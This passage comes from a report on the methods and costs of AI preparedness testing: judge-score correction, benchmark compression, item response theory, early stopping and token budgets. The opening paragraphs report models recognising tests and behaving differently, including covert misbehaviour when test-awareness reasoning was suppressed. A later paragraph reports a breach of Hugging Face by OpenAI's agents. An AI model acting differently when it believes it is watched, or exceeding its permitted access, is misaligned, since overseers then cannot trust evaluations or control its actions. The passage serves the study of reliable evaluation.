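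If suspicion caused that difference, its effect on the measured rate would depend on how often the model suspected a test. A model that suspected a test in a fifth of episodes would have a measured rate of 36% instead of 39%, and one that always suspected a test would have a rate of 24%. But the cause is uncertain, because the most dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. Suspicion also does not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation, decided the evaluators wanted it to pour a substance, and poured it.

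Experiments that change a model's reasoning provide better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. The effect probably varies between models and behaviours, so developers can't apply one standard correction.

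Discarding suspicious transcripts helps only a little. Gupta and colleagues removed transcripts in which the model seemed aware of the test or the scenario was unrealistic or invalid, and the rate of self-preferential bias rose slightly. This method misses transcripts in which the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

Another approach is to build tests from real use. OpenAI researchers take a recorded conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own, so the real user's words are kept. Li and colleagues examined whether this removes traces of the model that wrote the original replies. Even after they replaced up to nine messages, the identity of that model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Conversations with Claude models seemed the most realistic, whichever model was judging. Developers should therefore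 use conversations from the same family of models as the one they are testing, although the result does not show that models recognise OpenAI's tests as tests. The method is also limited because real conversations are rarely dangerous.

### Correcting automatic scores with human labels

Some scoring errors can be corrected without having people read every transcript. Boyeau and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, combine many automatic labels with a small random sample of human ones. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

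estimated rate = judge's rate on unlabelled transcripts + (human rate − judge's rate) on labelled transcripts

Suppose a judge model finds flattery in 300 of 1,000 transcripts, or 30%. People then label another 100 transcripts, chosen at random from the same test. The judge finds flattery in 32 of these. People agree about 24 of them and find four that the judge missed, for a total of 28. The judge's rate was 4 points too high on this sample, and subtracting 4 points from the original 30% gives a corrected estimate of 26%.

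The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 4.5 for the 100 human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 145 human labels. In experiments with GPT-4, Boyeau and colleagues found that automatic labels increased the effective number of human labels by up to 50%. In this example, the simple formula stops helping if people and the judge disagree on more than about 18% of transcripts. The full method prevents this by giving less weight to an unreliable judge.

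The correction applies only to the scoring. If the scenarios are unrealistic, or the target model behaves well because it recognises the test, the estimate will be wrong for real use even if people label the transcripts correctly.

It also changes where a developer should spend money. Running 10,000 automatic rollouts instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error only from 3.7 points to 3.5, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample. The extra rollouts would take 99,000 more calls for five-turn conversations with 11 calls each. Having people label 400 transcripts instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to about 2.3 points.

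## Experiments that reach the same result with fewer items

Human labels improve the scoring of rollouts a developer has already run, but the developer may also be able to run fewer rollouts. Benchmark compression means estimating the result of a full test from a partial run, and research on it has grown rapidly since 2024. Ling and colleagues cite studies of three widely used tests in which fewer than 20% of the items gave nearly the same results as the full sets. But many of the methods rely on records of how earlier models answered, which a newly generated preparedness test doesn't have.

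### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments share a design. Researchers start with the results of many models on every item in a test. They hold out some models and use the others to choose a subset of items. They then estimate each held-out model's score on the full test from its results on the subset alone, and compare the estimate with the model's actual score.

The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and full scores. Many papers also report how well the estimates preserve the ranking of the models, which is easier to achieve. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the full test, and 65%, 75% and 85% on the subset. The subset ranks the models correctly, but every score is 5 points too high. A developer with an indicative threshold of 72% would wrongly conclude that the middle model had reached it.

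A random sample is the natural baseline. With 100 random items and a 50% pass rate, the standard error is 5 points, which corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 4 points. A method with a mean absolute error of 2 points on 100 items is therefore as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

These experiments use the score on the full dataset as the correct value. If a synthetic dataset has mistakes in its answer key, a subset that gives nearly the same score will reproduce the error they cause.

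Ling and colleagues sorted their 119 papers mainly by how each method decides what to run:

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Fixed subset, from random sampling or the content of the items | 10 |
| Fixed subset, from earlier models' answers | 26 |
| Fixed subset, from a cheap signal about the target model | 15 |
| Joint reduction of several tests | 14 |
| Adaptive choice of items during the test | 21 |
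| Early stopping and similar decisions | 15 |
| Analysis of tests and of compression itself | 18 |

Ten of the 15 papers that use an easily obtained signal about the target model save human reviews rather than rollouts, including the one by Boyeau and colleagues on correcting a judge's scores. The catalogue lists safety as a subject for only six of the 119 papers. Most of the evidence comes from tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so applying it to preparedness tests partly relies on extrapolation.

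### Sampling by group and by content

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* was an early study of how much random sampling could shrink a benchmark. It used the results of 37 models on HELM, which has 16 main scenarios. Cutting the number of examples tenfold barely changed the models' ranks. After a 400-fold cut, to about 160 examples in all, the models still fell into the same groups of roughly two to five.

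With a few hundred examples, the groups shrank to about two models each, and the full set of 65,000 did no better. The small samples therefore lost little partly because the full benchmark could not separate neighbouring models either. This makes the result less reassuring for a developer who wants to compare a new model with its immediate predecessor.

Dropping whole scenarios worked much worse. The researchers repeatedly drew different sets of scenarios from HELM's 16 and found that the choice could easily have changed the ranking, the scores and the winner. This fits the theory of related items, so a developer shrinking a Bloom suite should probably remove variations before base scenarios.

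The paper also proposes evaluating models on more examples if they appear to rank near the top. On HELM, this reduced computation by a factor of up to 200, with only minor changes to the ranking. A developer could similarly use more examples for models that score near a threshold.

Stratified sampling takes a share of items from every group, so that no group is left out by chance. This is easy with synthetic sets if the generator recorded the seed or taxonomy branch of each item. Other methods create groups by comparing the items' text, the skills they require or the reasoning they involve. Evaluators then run one or more representatives of each group and weight each group's results by its size.

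None of this requires earlier answers. But Ling and colleagues warn that items that look different may still test similar abilities, like the questions above about a baker's rolls and a plumber's pipes.

### Learning from earlier models' answers

Past results show directly which questions the same models tend to get right or wrong. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) listed earlier models' results on each question, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. They used a standard clustering method to group questions with similar lists, and kept only the question nearest the centre of each cluster. Each kept question is weighted by the size of its cluster, so one that represents 300 of 1,000 questions counts for 30% of the estimated score.

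For MMLU, the researchers had results for 395 models. They used three-quarters of them to choose questions and the rest to measure the error. With their best method, 100 of about 14,000 questions were enough to estimate a model's score to within about 2 points on average. In one split, the error exceeded 4 points for only one of the 99 test models, an extremely weak one. The method was similarly accurate on three other benchmarks, with up to 100 questions per scenario. Most versions of the method still worked when the test models were newer than those used to choose the questions.

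Clustering questions by past answers did worse on 40 models specialised for fields such as programming, biology or finance. A specialised model can be strong on some questions in a cluster and weak on others, so one question no longer represents the rest. This is a problem for preparedness tests, because developers particularly want accurate measurements of models that are unusually strong in biology.

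*tinyBenchmarks* also tested clusters based on item response theory, a way to describe how hard each item is and to predict answers that nobody has collected. Specialised models affected these clusters only slightly.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams taken by people. From a record of answers, it estimates each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability on a common scale. The two-parameter version gives the chance of a correct answer as:

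P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing.

The formula also shows how much an answer tells evaluators about ability. Statisticians call this quantity information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

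Take an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2:

| Model's ability | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The item is most useful for a model with an ability of 1, because that model's result is hardest to predict. A model with an ability of 3 will almost certainly pass, so we learn little from its answer.

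Information adds up over independent items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Ten items like this one give a standard error of 0.32 for a model with an ability of 1, but it would take about 140 to get the same precision for a model with an ability of 3. A large set of easy questions is therefore a poor way to measure the upper limit of a strong model's ability.

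Once evaluators have estimated a model's ability, they can predict its results on items it never attempted. Suppose a model attempts 100 of 1,000 questions and passes 62. If the formula predicts an average pass rate of 65% on the other 900, the estimated full score is (62 + 585) / 1,000, or 64.7%. Maia Polo and colleagues combined this kind of prediction with the weighted score from the representative questions. The combination always matched or improved on the weighted score alone.

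Some evidence suggests that the approach also works for safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The researchers could predict a model's performance using 1% to 3% of the questions. They also used the method to detect undisclosed changes to a model. But these benchmarks already had a long record of answers, so the result does not show that the method would work on a new test.

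### When the fitted model misleads

Unlike exams for people, which usually have many test-takers and few questions, AI benchmarks have thousands of questions and perhaps a few dozen models, many of which may have very similar abilities. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated answers under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting item response theory to the answers. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them but gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

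Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, found similar fragility in results for 12 models on 29,309 questions. When the fitted difficulties were treated as exact, 88% of the questions appeared to give almost no information about a model at the top of the ability range. Allowing for uncertainty in the difficulties reduced this share to 6.5%. An evaluator who ignored that uncertainty could therefore discard most of the test for the strongest model without good reason.

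Choosing questions by how much information they provide did not reliably beat choosing them at random, either. With 200 questions scored by simple accuracy, the standard rule produced a ranking that agreed with the reference at 0.53, where 1 means identical rankings. A rule that allowed for uncertainty reached 0.77, and random selection reached 0.86 to 0.88.

Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the reference ranking, which came from the same fitted model using all the questions. Almost any reasonable subset could recover that ranking, so careful selection could add little. For this reason, and because the experiment included only 12 models, the result is weak evidence against selection in general. It does show why any claimed saving needs a comparison with a random sample of the same size.

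The study also found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models had clearly different abilities. This is surprising because a simple accuracy score on a test this large would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. Much of the uncertainty probably comes from the fitted statistical model rather than a shortage of questions.

### Choosing items during the test

For any given model, a fixed subset contains some items that are too easy or too hard. An adaptive test avoids this by updating its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, then choosing the unused item that is most informative at that ability. It would choose the item in the table for a model with an estimated ability of 1, but a harder one if the estimate were 3.

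Giving each model items near its own level makes raw scores hard to interpret, because a weak model and a strong one may both pass about half their items. Evaluators have to use the fitted statistical model to convert each ability estimate into a score for the full dataset, so errors in the statistical model directly affect that score.

The most informative item may also be expensive. For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected results for 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. For GPT-4o, the average question about errors in data tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. The researchers divided each item's information by the number of tokens it was likely to use. By this measure, an item with information of 0.3 that uses 100 tokens is better than one with information of 1 that uses 6,000,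 because it gives 18 times as much information per token.

They tested the method by predicting scores on 112 tasks the target model had not attempted. Adaptive selection reached an average error below 7 points after 16 items. Taking each item's token use into account cut the tokens needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Simply choosing the items that used the fewest tokens did not work well.

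Using eight times as many items, 128 instead of 16, reduced the error only from just under 7 points to just under 6. An error of that size is acceptable for a rough profile of a model's abilities, but it is much too large to settle whether a model that scores 68% has reached a 70% threshold. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Preliminary tests suggested that the results would apply to them too, but their token use is harder to predict.

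### A changing agent in production

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared several methods on an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's developers tested it repeatedly as they changed its models, prompts and tools. Each run of the main test had 519 questions and took about three hours. The researchers used 287 runs from the first four weeks to prepare the methods, then tested them on 287 later runs.

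The table shows the average error when each method ran 200 questions, using the better way of estimating the full score for the fixed subsets:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clusters based on past answers | 2.12 points |
| Clusters based on item response estimates | 2.07 points |
| Random sample | 1.79 points |
| Fixed subset spread across difficulty levels | 1.40 points |
| Adaptive test with one ability per run | 1.37 points |
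| Adaptive test with several abilities per run | 1.03 points |

Both kinds of clustering did worse than random sampling, unlike in *tinyBenchmarks*. She and Lin suggest that versions of one agent produce fewer distinct patterns of answers than hundreds of unrelated models. Random sampling was also a stronger baseline here, because the 200 sampled questions were 39% of the test.

A random sample would need about 330 questions to match the error of the best adaptive method, and about 260 to match that of the simple subset based on difficulty. The company nevertheless deployed the simple subset, because it needs no sequential selection and gives every version the same questions. Without any adjustment, the subset also had a lower error than random sampling on 299 runs of five other kinds of agent (1.47 points compared with 1.86).

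Reusing old results, called caching, was less successful. This method skips questions that the agent has almost always passed or almost always failed in recent runs, and records the usual result. Caching ran 69% of the test and gave an error of 1.54 points, while a random sample of 67% gave an error of 0.93. Caching preserved rankings well, but it misses any change in results on the skipped questions. In a preparedness test, a change would matter most on a question that every earlier version failed.

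She and Lin recommend running the full test from time to time and updating the subset after major changes to the agent. They did not test whether the subsets would lead to the same release decisions as the full benchmark.

### Stopping early

A developer may not need to decide the number of items in advance. If a model is clearly below a threshold after 50 items, running another 450 may be pointless. But it is risky to check repeatedly and stop as soon as the usual 95% interval excludes the threshold.

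Suppose a model's true pass rate is exactly at the threshold. With one check, the interval has a 5% chance of excluding the threshold. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval will exclude it rises to about 19%. With unlimited checks, an interval will eventually exclude it, so the developer could reach a firm conclusion in either direction just by waiting for a lucky or unlucky run of answers.

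One simple correction divides the 5% risk among the checks. With ten checks, each interval would need to be a 99.5% interval, which extends 2.81 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. Excluding the threshold at a given check would then take about twice as many items. Other designs lose less precision. Some methods in Ling and colleagues' review use "anytime-valid" intervals, which remain reliable even if evaluators check after every result.

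Early stopping saves little when a model is close to the threshold or when two similar models are being compared, because the developer may run the full set and still have no clear result. Some methods avoid long tests by fixing the total amount of testing and using more of it on close contenders, but this redistributes the testing instead of reducing it.

### How many tasks a decision needs

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results from four sets of agent tasks to test whether a partial run would lead to the same conclusion as the full benchmark about which of two agents was better. A partial run could also leave a comparison unresolved.

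Huang counted a partial run as sufficient only if it met three requirements across all the comparisons. First, its conclusion could be wrong in at most 5% of the comparisons where the full benchmark favoured the tested agent, and in at most 5% of the others. Second, a conclusion could come before the run had covered the required groups of tasks, such as different software projects, in at most 5% of all comparisons, including unresolved ones. Third, at most 25% of the comparisons could remain unresolved.

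The share of tasks needed to identify the better agent varied widely:

| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service with tools) | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | More than 95% |

The error rate alone would not have shown this difference. With 25% of the tasks, the partial runs on SWE-bench Verified met the targets for errors and coverage, but they made few errors because they left 94% of the comparisons unresolved. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of the comparisons remained unresolved even with 95% of the tasks.

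The share of tasks needed also depended on the requirements. If one agent had to beat the other by more than 5 points, 55% of SWE-bench Lite's tasks were enough, and at 10 points 35% were enough. Loosening the coverage rule by one task per group made 75% enough to identify the better agent without a required margin. The high figures therefore partly reflect a strict standard, and a developer with a different standard would need to repeat the calculation.

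Running the cheapest tasks first failed badly on tau-bench. A quarter of the tasks used only 11.5% of the cost, but the runs never covered the required groups. They missed four of the five cases where one agent really was more than 5 points better, including both where the gap was more than 10 points. Cheap tasks may come mostly from one kind of problem, which would explain the failure, though the data came from only four agents.

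### What a good average can hide

A subset of a benchmark's questions can give the right overall score and still miss a model's weaknesses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, grouped the questions in eight multilingual benchmarks by skill. They then checked whether subsets of the questions could identify the three groups where each model did worst.

With 10% of the questions, random sampling closely preserved the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.94, but found only 41% of the models' weakest question groups. The *tinyBenchmarks* method had a correlation of 0.96 but still missed about one of each model's three weakest groups. A new method, which takes at least one question from every group and adjusts its predictions to each model, found 9 percentage points more of the weakest groups than the next best method. Its ranking correlation was about 0.02 below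 the best.

The same problem is more serious in tests for rare failures. Suppose a full set has 1,000 scenarios and a model behaves dangerously in five of them, a rate of 0.5%. A random subset of 100 has a 59% chance of containing none of the five. The estimated rate would then be zero, which is off by only half a percentage point, so the subset would look very accurate by the usual measure while giving the developer no sign of the dangerous behaviour.

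Choosing scenarios by earlier models' results could make this worse. If earlier models behaved safely in all five scenarios, those results would give a developer no reason to keep them. A developer looking for rare failures needs the methods described earlier for bounding or targeting them, not an average estimated from fewer items.

### Using partial runs in preparedness tests

For a new synthetic set, building a record of answers may take more rollouts than it saves. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 items on 20 earlier models to choose the best 100. This takes 20,000 rollouts, and the subset then saves 900 rollouts for each new model. The developer would have to test 23 new models before the method saved more rollouts than it used. If the developer regularly replaces the items to prevent leaks into training data, the record becomes useless each time.

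The initial expense is easier to justify if the developer would have run the full set on the earlier models anyway, or if it will test successive checkpoints often. If the developer will use the set on only a few models, a stratified random sample is safer. It needs no earlier answers, and the seed or taxonomy labels already provide the groups.

Old records also contain little information about abilities that earlier models lacked. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items were too hard for every earlier model. These items have identical records, so clustering by past answers puts them in one cluster with one representative, which counts for 10% of the score. If a new model can solve half of them, its estimated score will be 5 points too high if it solves the representative and 5 points too low if it doesn't. Item response theory has a similar problem, because when every earlier model fails a set of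 items, their answers don't show which items are just out of reach and which are nearly impossible.

Maia Polo and colleagues warn that rapid gains in capability could cause such errors, and recommend updating the chosen questions with results from newer models. Ling and colleagues also cite evidence that when new models are much better than earlier ones, the advantage of using past answers can shrink so much that random sampling remains competitive. Preparedness tests are most important when a model may have made such a jump. Developers could reduce the risk by always running the items that no earlier model has solved, and running a smaller sample of only the rest.

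A partial run can still be useful for screening. If a method has an average error of 2 points and its errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of its estimates will be within 5 points of the full score. With an indicative threshold of 70%, a developer could treat an estimate of 50% as clearly below the threshold and run the full set for any estimate between 65% and 75%. That range should be wider if the method has only been shown to work on older models. The full score also has sampling error, so a full score of 69% may not settle the decision.

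## Spending records and token-budget tests for long agent tasks

Partial runs save much less on agent tasks than on single questions. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of published costs, they can cut costs by at most 100- to 200-fold on question sets while still ranking models correctly, but by only 2- to 3.5-fold on agent tasks. A developer therefore still has to pay for much of a long agent test, and also has to decide how long each rollout may run.

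### What evaluations have cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed public record of spending on agent tests. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The logs hold 2.5 billion tokens, so the average rollout used about 115,000 tokens at roughly $16 per million.

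Costs varied widely around that average. Running one agent cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. The scaffold also affected cost. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, which would have raised their total bill by half. The $40,000 total therefore partly reflects what the team could afford. Later records are also missing results for some models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 HAL rollouts from 54 models, but only nine of those models appear on every benchmark.

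The $40,000 covers computing but not staff time. Before the team built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. OpenAI donated credits for testing its models, so the team probably paid less than $40,000.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar total of about $46,000 for 242 runs, each of one agent on one benchmark. The paper attributes the difference to runs added to HAL after the original count. The two totals therefore largely describe the same spending, and one doesn't confirm the other, although Hugging Face calls the paper's total an independent reproduction.

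Hugging Face also estimates that a statistically credible version of HAL would cost about $320,000, which is the original bill multiplied by eight attempts per task. Under the assumptions of Miller's example, where chance variation between attempts at the same task contributes twice as much variance as differences between tasks, eight attempts would cut the standard error by only 35%, while eight times as many independent tasks would cut it by 65%. The stronger reason to pay for repeated attempts is to measure consistency. In one customer-service test, success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts.

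Reasoning models can make even short tasks expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. At that price, one attempt at each item in a synthetic set of 1,000 would cost about $3 million.

Judging can cost more than the rollouts. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Hugging Face estimates that the rollouts cost about $8,000 with OpenAI's o1 as the agent. Grading adds $1,320 with the small o3-mini as the judge, but would add about $16,600 with o1, a difference that a count of calls would not show.

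More recent evaluations can be inexpensive. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that running the same 555 business-software tasks cost from $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna to $191 with Claude Opus 5, a 40-fold range. Opus passed 11 more tasks than Luna, a difference of two percentage points, which is about what chance alone would produce. These costs exclude the simulated users and the judge, and some are based on promotional prices.

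METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reported much larger sums. It spent roughly $400,000 in six days investigating the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and in October 2026 it estimated that two months would cost over $10 million. At the earlier daily rate, two months would cost about $4 million, so the estimate implies much higher daily spending. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR worked on site at OpenAI without payment, and that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

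What an evaluator pays for model use can differ greatly from what that use is worth. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reported that thieves used a stolen METR key to consume $600,000 worth of credits, and that METR was not paying for those tokens. For comparison, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Without donated credits, an evaluator of that size could hardly pay for two months of such investigation.

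### Two opposite price trends

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

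The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it initially fell 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year. They also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

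Both trends can occur at once because the best models use far more computation. In an example from the paper, the price of inference falls 10-fold, but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The evidence for the rise is thin because the paper has only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

The evidence is also weakest for agent tasks, which matter most here. SWE-bench Verified was the only agent test in the study, and Gundlach and colleagues used 13 price points to estimate that its price fell 4.7-fold a year. The 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise, so a developer can't assume that long agent tasks are getting cheaper as fast as exam questions.

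### Why early testing costs most

Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough testing of new models is expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year across the field, because reasoning models do better the more someone spends on running them. But the abilities this testing reveals soon become cheap enough for many people to use, so an evaluator who waits for lower prices will find out about an ability at about the same time as everyone else.

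Suppose a developer wants to run 50 long rollouts that cost $800 each, or $40,000 in total. If the price falls 5-fold in a year, the same test will cost $8,000, and if it falls 13-fold, about $3,100. Waiting would save at least 80%, but by then anyone could buy a single rollout for $62 to $160, and the developer would have lost a year to prepare safeguards.

Cottier used Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall 9- to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. The argument depends only on prices falling fairly fast, so even the lowest estimates here support it, provided they also apply to dangerous tasks.

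These price trends apply less directly to a decision about releasing one model, because they describe the cheapest model that can reach a score, which is usually a newer one. Gundlach and colleagues note that companies rarely change the price of an existing proprietary model, with exceptions such as the 80% cut for o3. An expensive early test is therefore most useful for forecasting what later, cheaper models will be able to do. To judge the current model, a developer also needs to ask who could afford to run it at that level now.

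### AISI's experiments on token budgets

Cottier assumes that spending more reveals abilities that a cheaper test misses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how often this happens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, but ran all seven on only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

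Each model made five independent attempts at each task, with a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier turns with a summary so that the model could keep working. Models could revise and resubmit their answers, and in some runs they were told whether each answer was correct.

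For five of the benchmarks, the researchers compared the budgets that published tests usually allow with their own higher limits:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Higher budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
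| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gain depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The table shows almost no gain on the same tests because it starts from the highest budgets that evaluators already use. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the experiment included only 12 of its problems.

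The other two benchmarks tested hacking, one with a simulated company network and the other with a suite of 71 short exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. About 8% of the exercises in AISI's suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took as many as 50 million. All ten models tested on the suite were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

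A model needs little improvement to count as "still improving," however. McFadyen and colleagues apply the label if performance is rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 355 attempts per model, two late successes are enough. All ten models met this threshold, which is good evidence that some improvement remained, but doesn't show that it was large.

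The July summary also converts the results into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on the hacking exercises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. If a developer had set an indicative threshold of 8 hours, the same models would fall below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

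The larger token budget also raised the estimated rate of progress. AISI had previously found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Applying that increase to the earlier figure would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months.

AISI reports that the gap between newer and older models widens at higher budgets, while their order stays the same. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test. A small test that happened to contain many of those tasks could rank the models in the wrong order.

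Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis showed newer models using fewer tokens to solve the tasks within their reach. This supports Cottier's concern, because a test with a small budget misses the tasks that a new model has only just become able to do.

Small budgets also cut off the longest tasks first. Across 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed grew in proportion to the time a person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The relationship has a lot of scatter, and AISI has not tested it outside these two fields.

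### Which budget a safety test should use

In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that a single benchmark score hides trends that matter for safety. He proposed reporting performance as a curve over computing budgets and updating preparedness frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. Version 2 of OpenAI's Framework calls for testing with the most capable settings, but if a model keeps improving as its budget grows, there is no most capable budget setting to test.

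A curve lets readers apply a score to different threats. The low end shows what someone could do with little money, and the high end shows what a wealthy criminal group or a government could do. The slope at the high end shows whether the test stopped too early. Falling prices are another reason to report a curve. If the price of a given ability falls 5- to 13-fold a year, a result that takes 20 times an ordinary budget today will fit within one in about 14 to 22 months.

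METR (2026) observes that when scores barely change with spending, as on HealthBench, a single score at a reasonable budget is enough and no curve is needed. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined. This conflicts with AISI's hacking results, probably because the effect of extra tokens depends on the task. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and try again.

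The feedback a model gets during a test has to be realistic. In AISI's hacking tests, the software told the model when it had succeeded, which is fair because a real attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. Someone planning a biological attack would have to wait weeks for the result of an experiment. A developer who gave a model instant feedback on biology questions might therefore overestimate what larger token budgets would achieve in practice.

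Measuring success at several token budgets need not take more tokens than testing the largest budget alone. McFadyen and colleagues record when each attempt first succeeds, so one attempt at 50 million tokens also shows whether the model would have succeeded at 5 million. Separate attempts at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 million tokens would take 87.5 million tokens per item, or 75% more. However, METR points out that the shortcut works only if the agent behaves the same way whatever its budget. An agent that knows its budget is small may skip planning that it would do with a large one.

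In its March 2026 work on hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so the same gain takes more tokens at larger budgets. For example, if each doubling added 3 points, going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens would take 2.5 million extra tokens per attempt, while going from 25 million to 50 million would take 25 million extra for the same 3 points.

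A developer could choose the top budget by asking what an attacker would pay for one success. METR describes a measure from Erol and colleagues:

expected cost of a success = cost of one attempt / chance that it succeeds

If a $40 attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker spends an average of $4,000 per success, compared with $2,000 if an $800 attempt succeeds 40% of the time. A test limited to $40 attempts would therefore overestimate the attacker's lowest cost per success by a factor of two. These averages assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success.

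Tests with high token budgets also take time that outside testers may not have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. They often share a connection that limits how fast they can send requests. If that limit were 500,000 tokens a minute, a test using 2.5 billion tokens would take about three and a half days. Unless developers give testers more time or faster access, testers may be unable to measure performance at the highest budgets even when they have the money.

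### The same budget spent two ways

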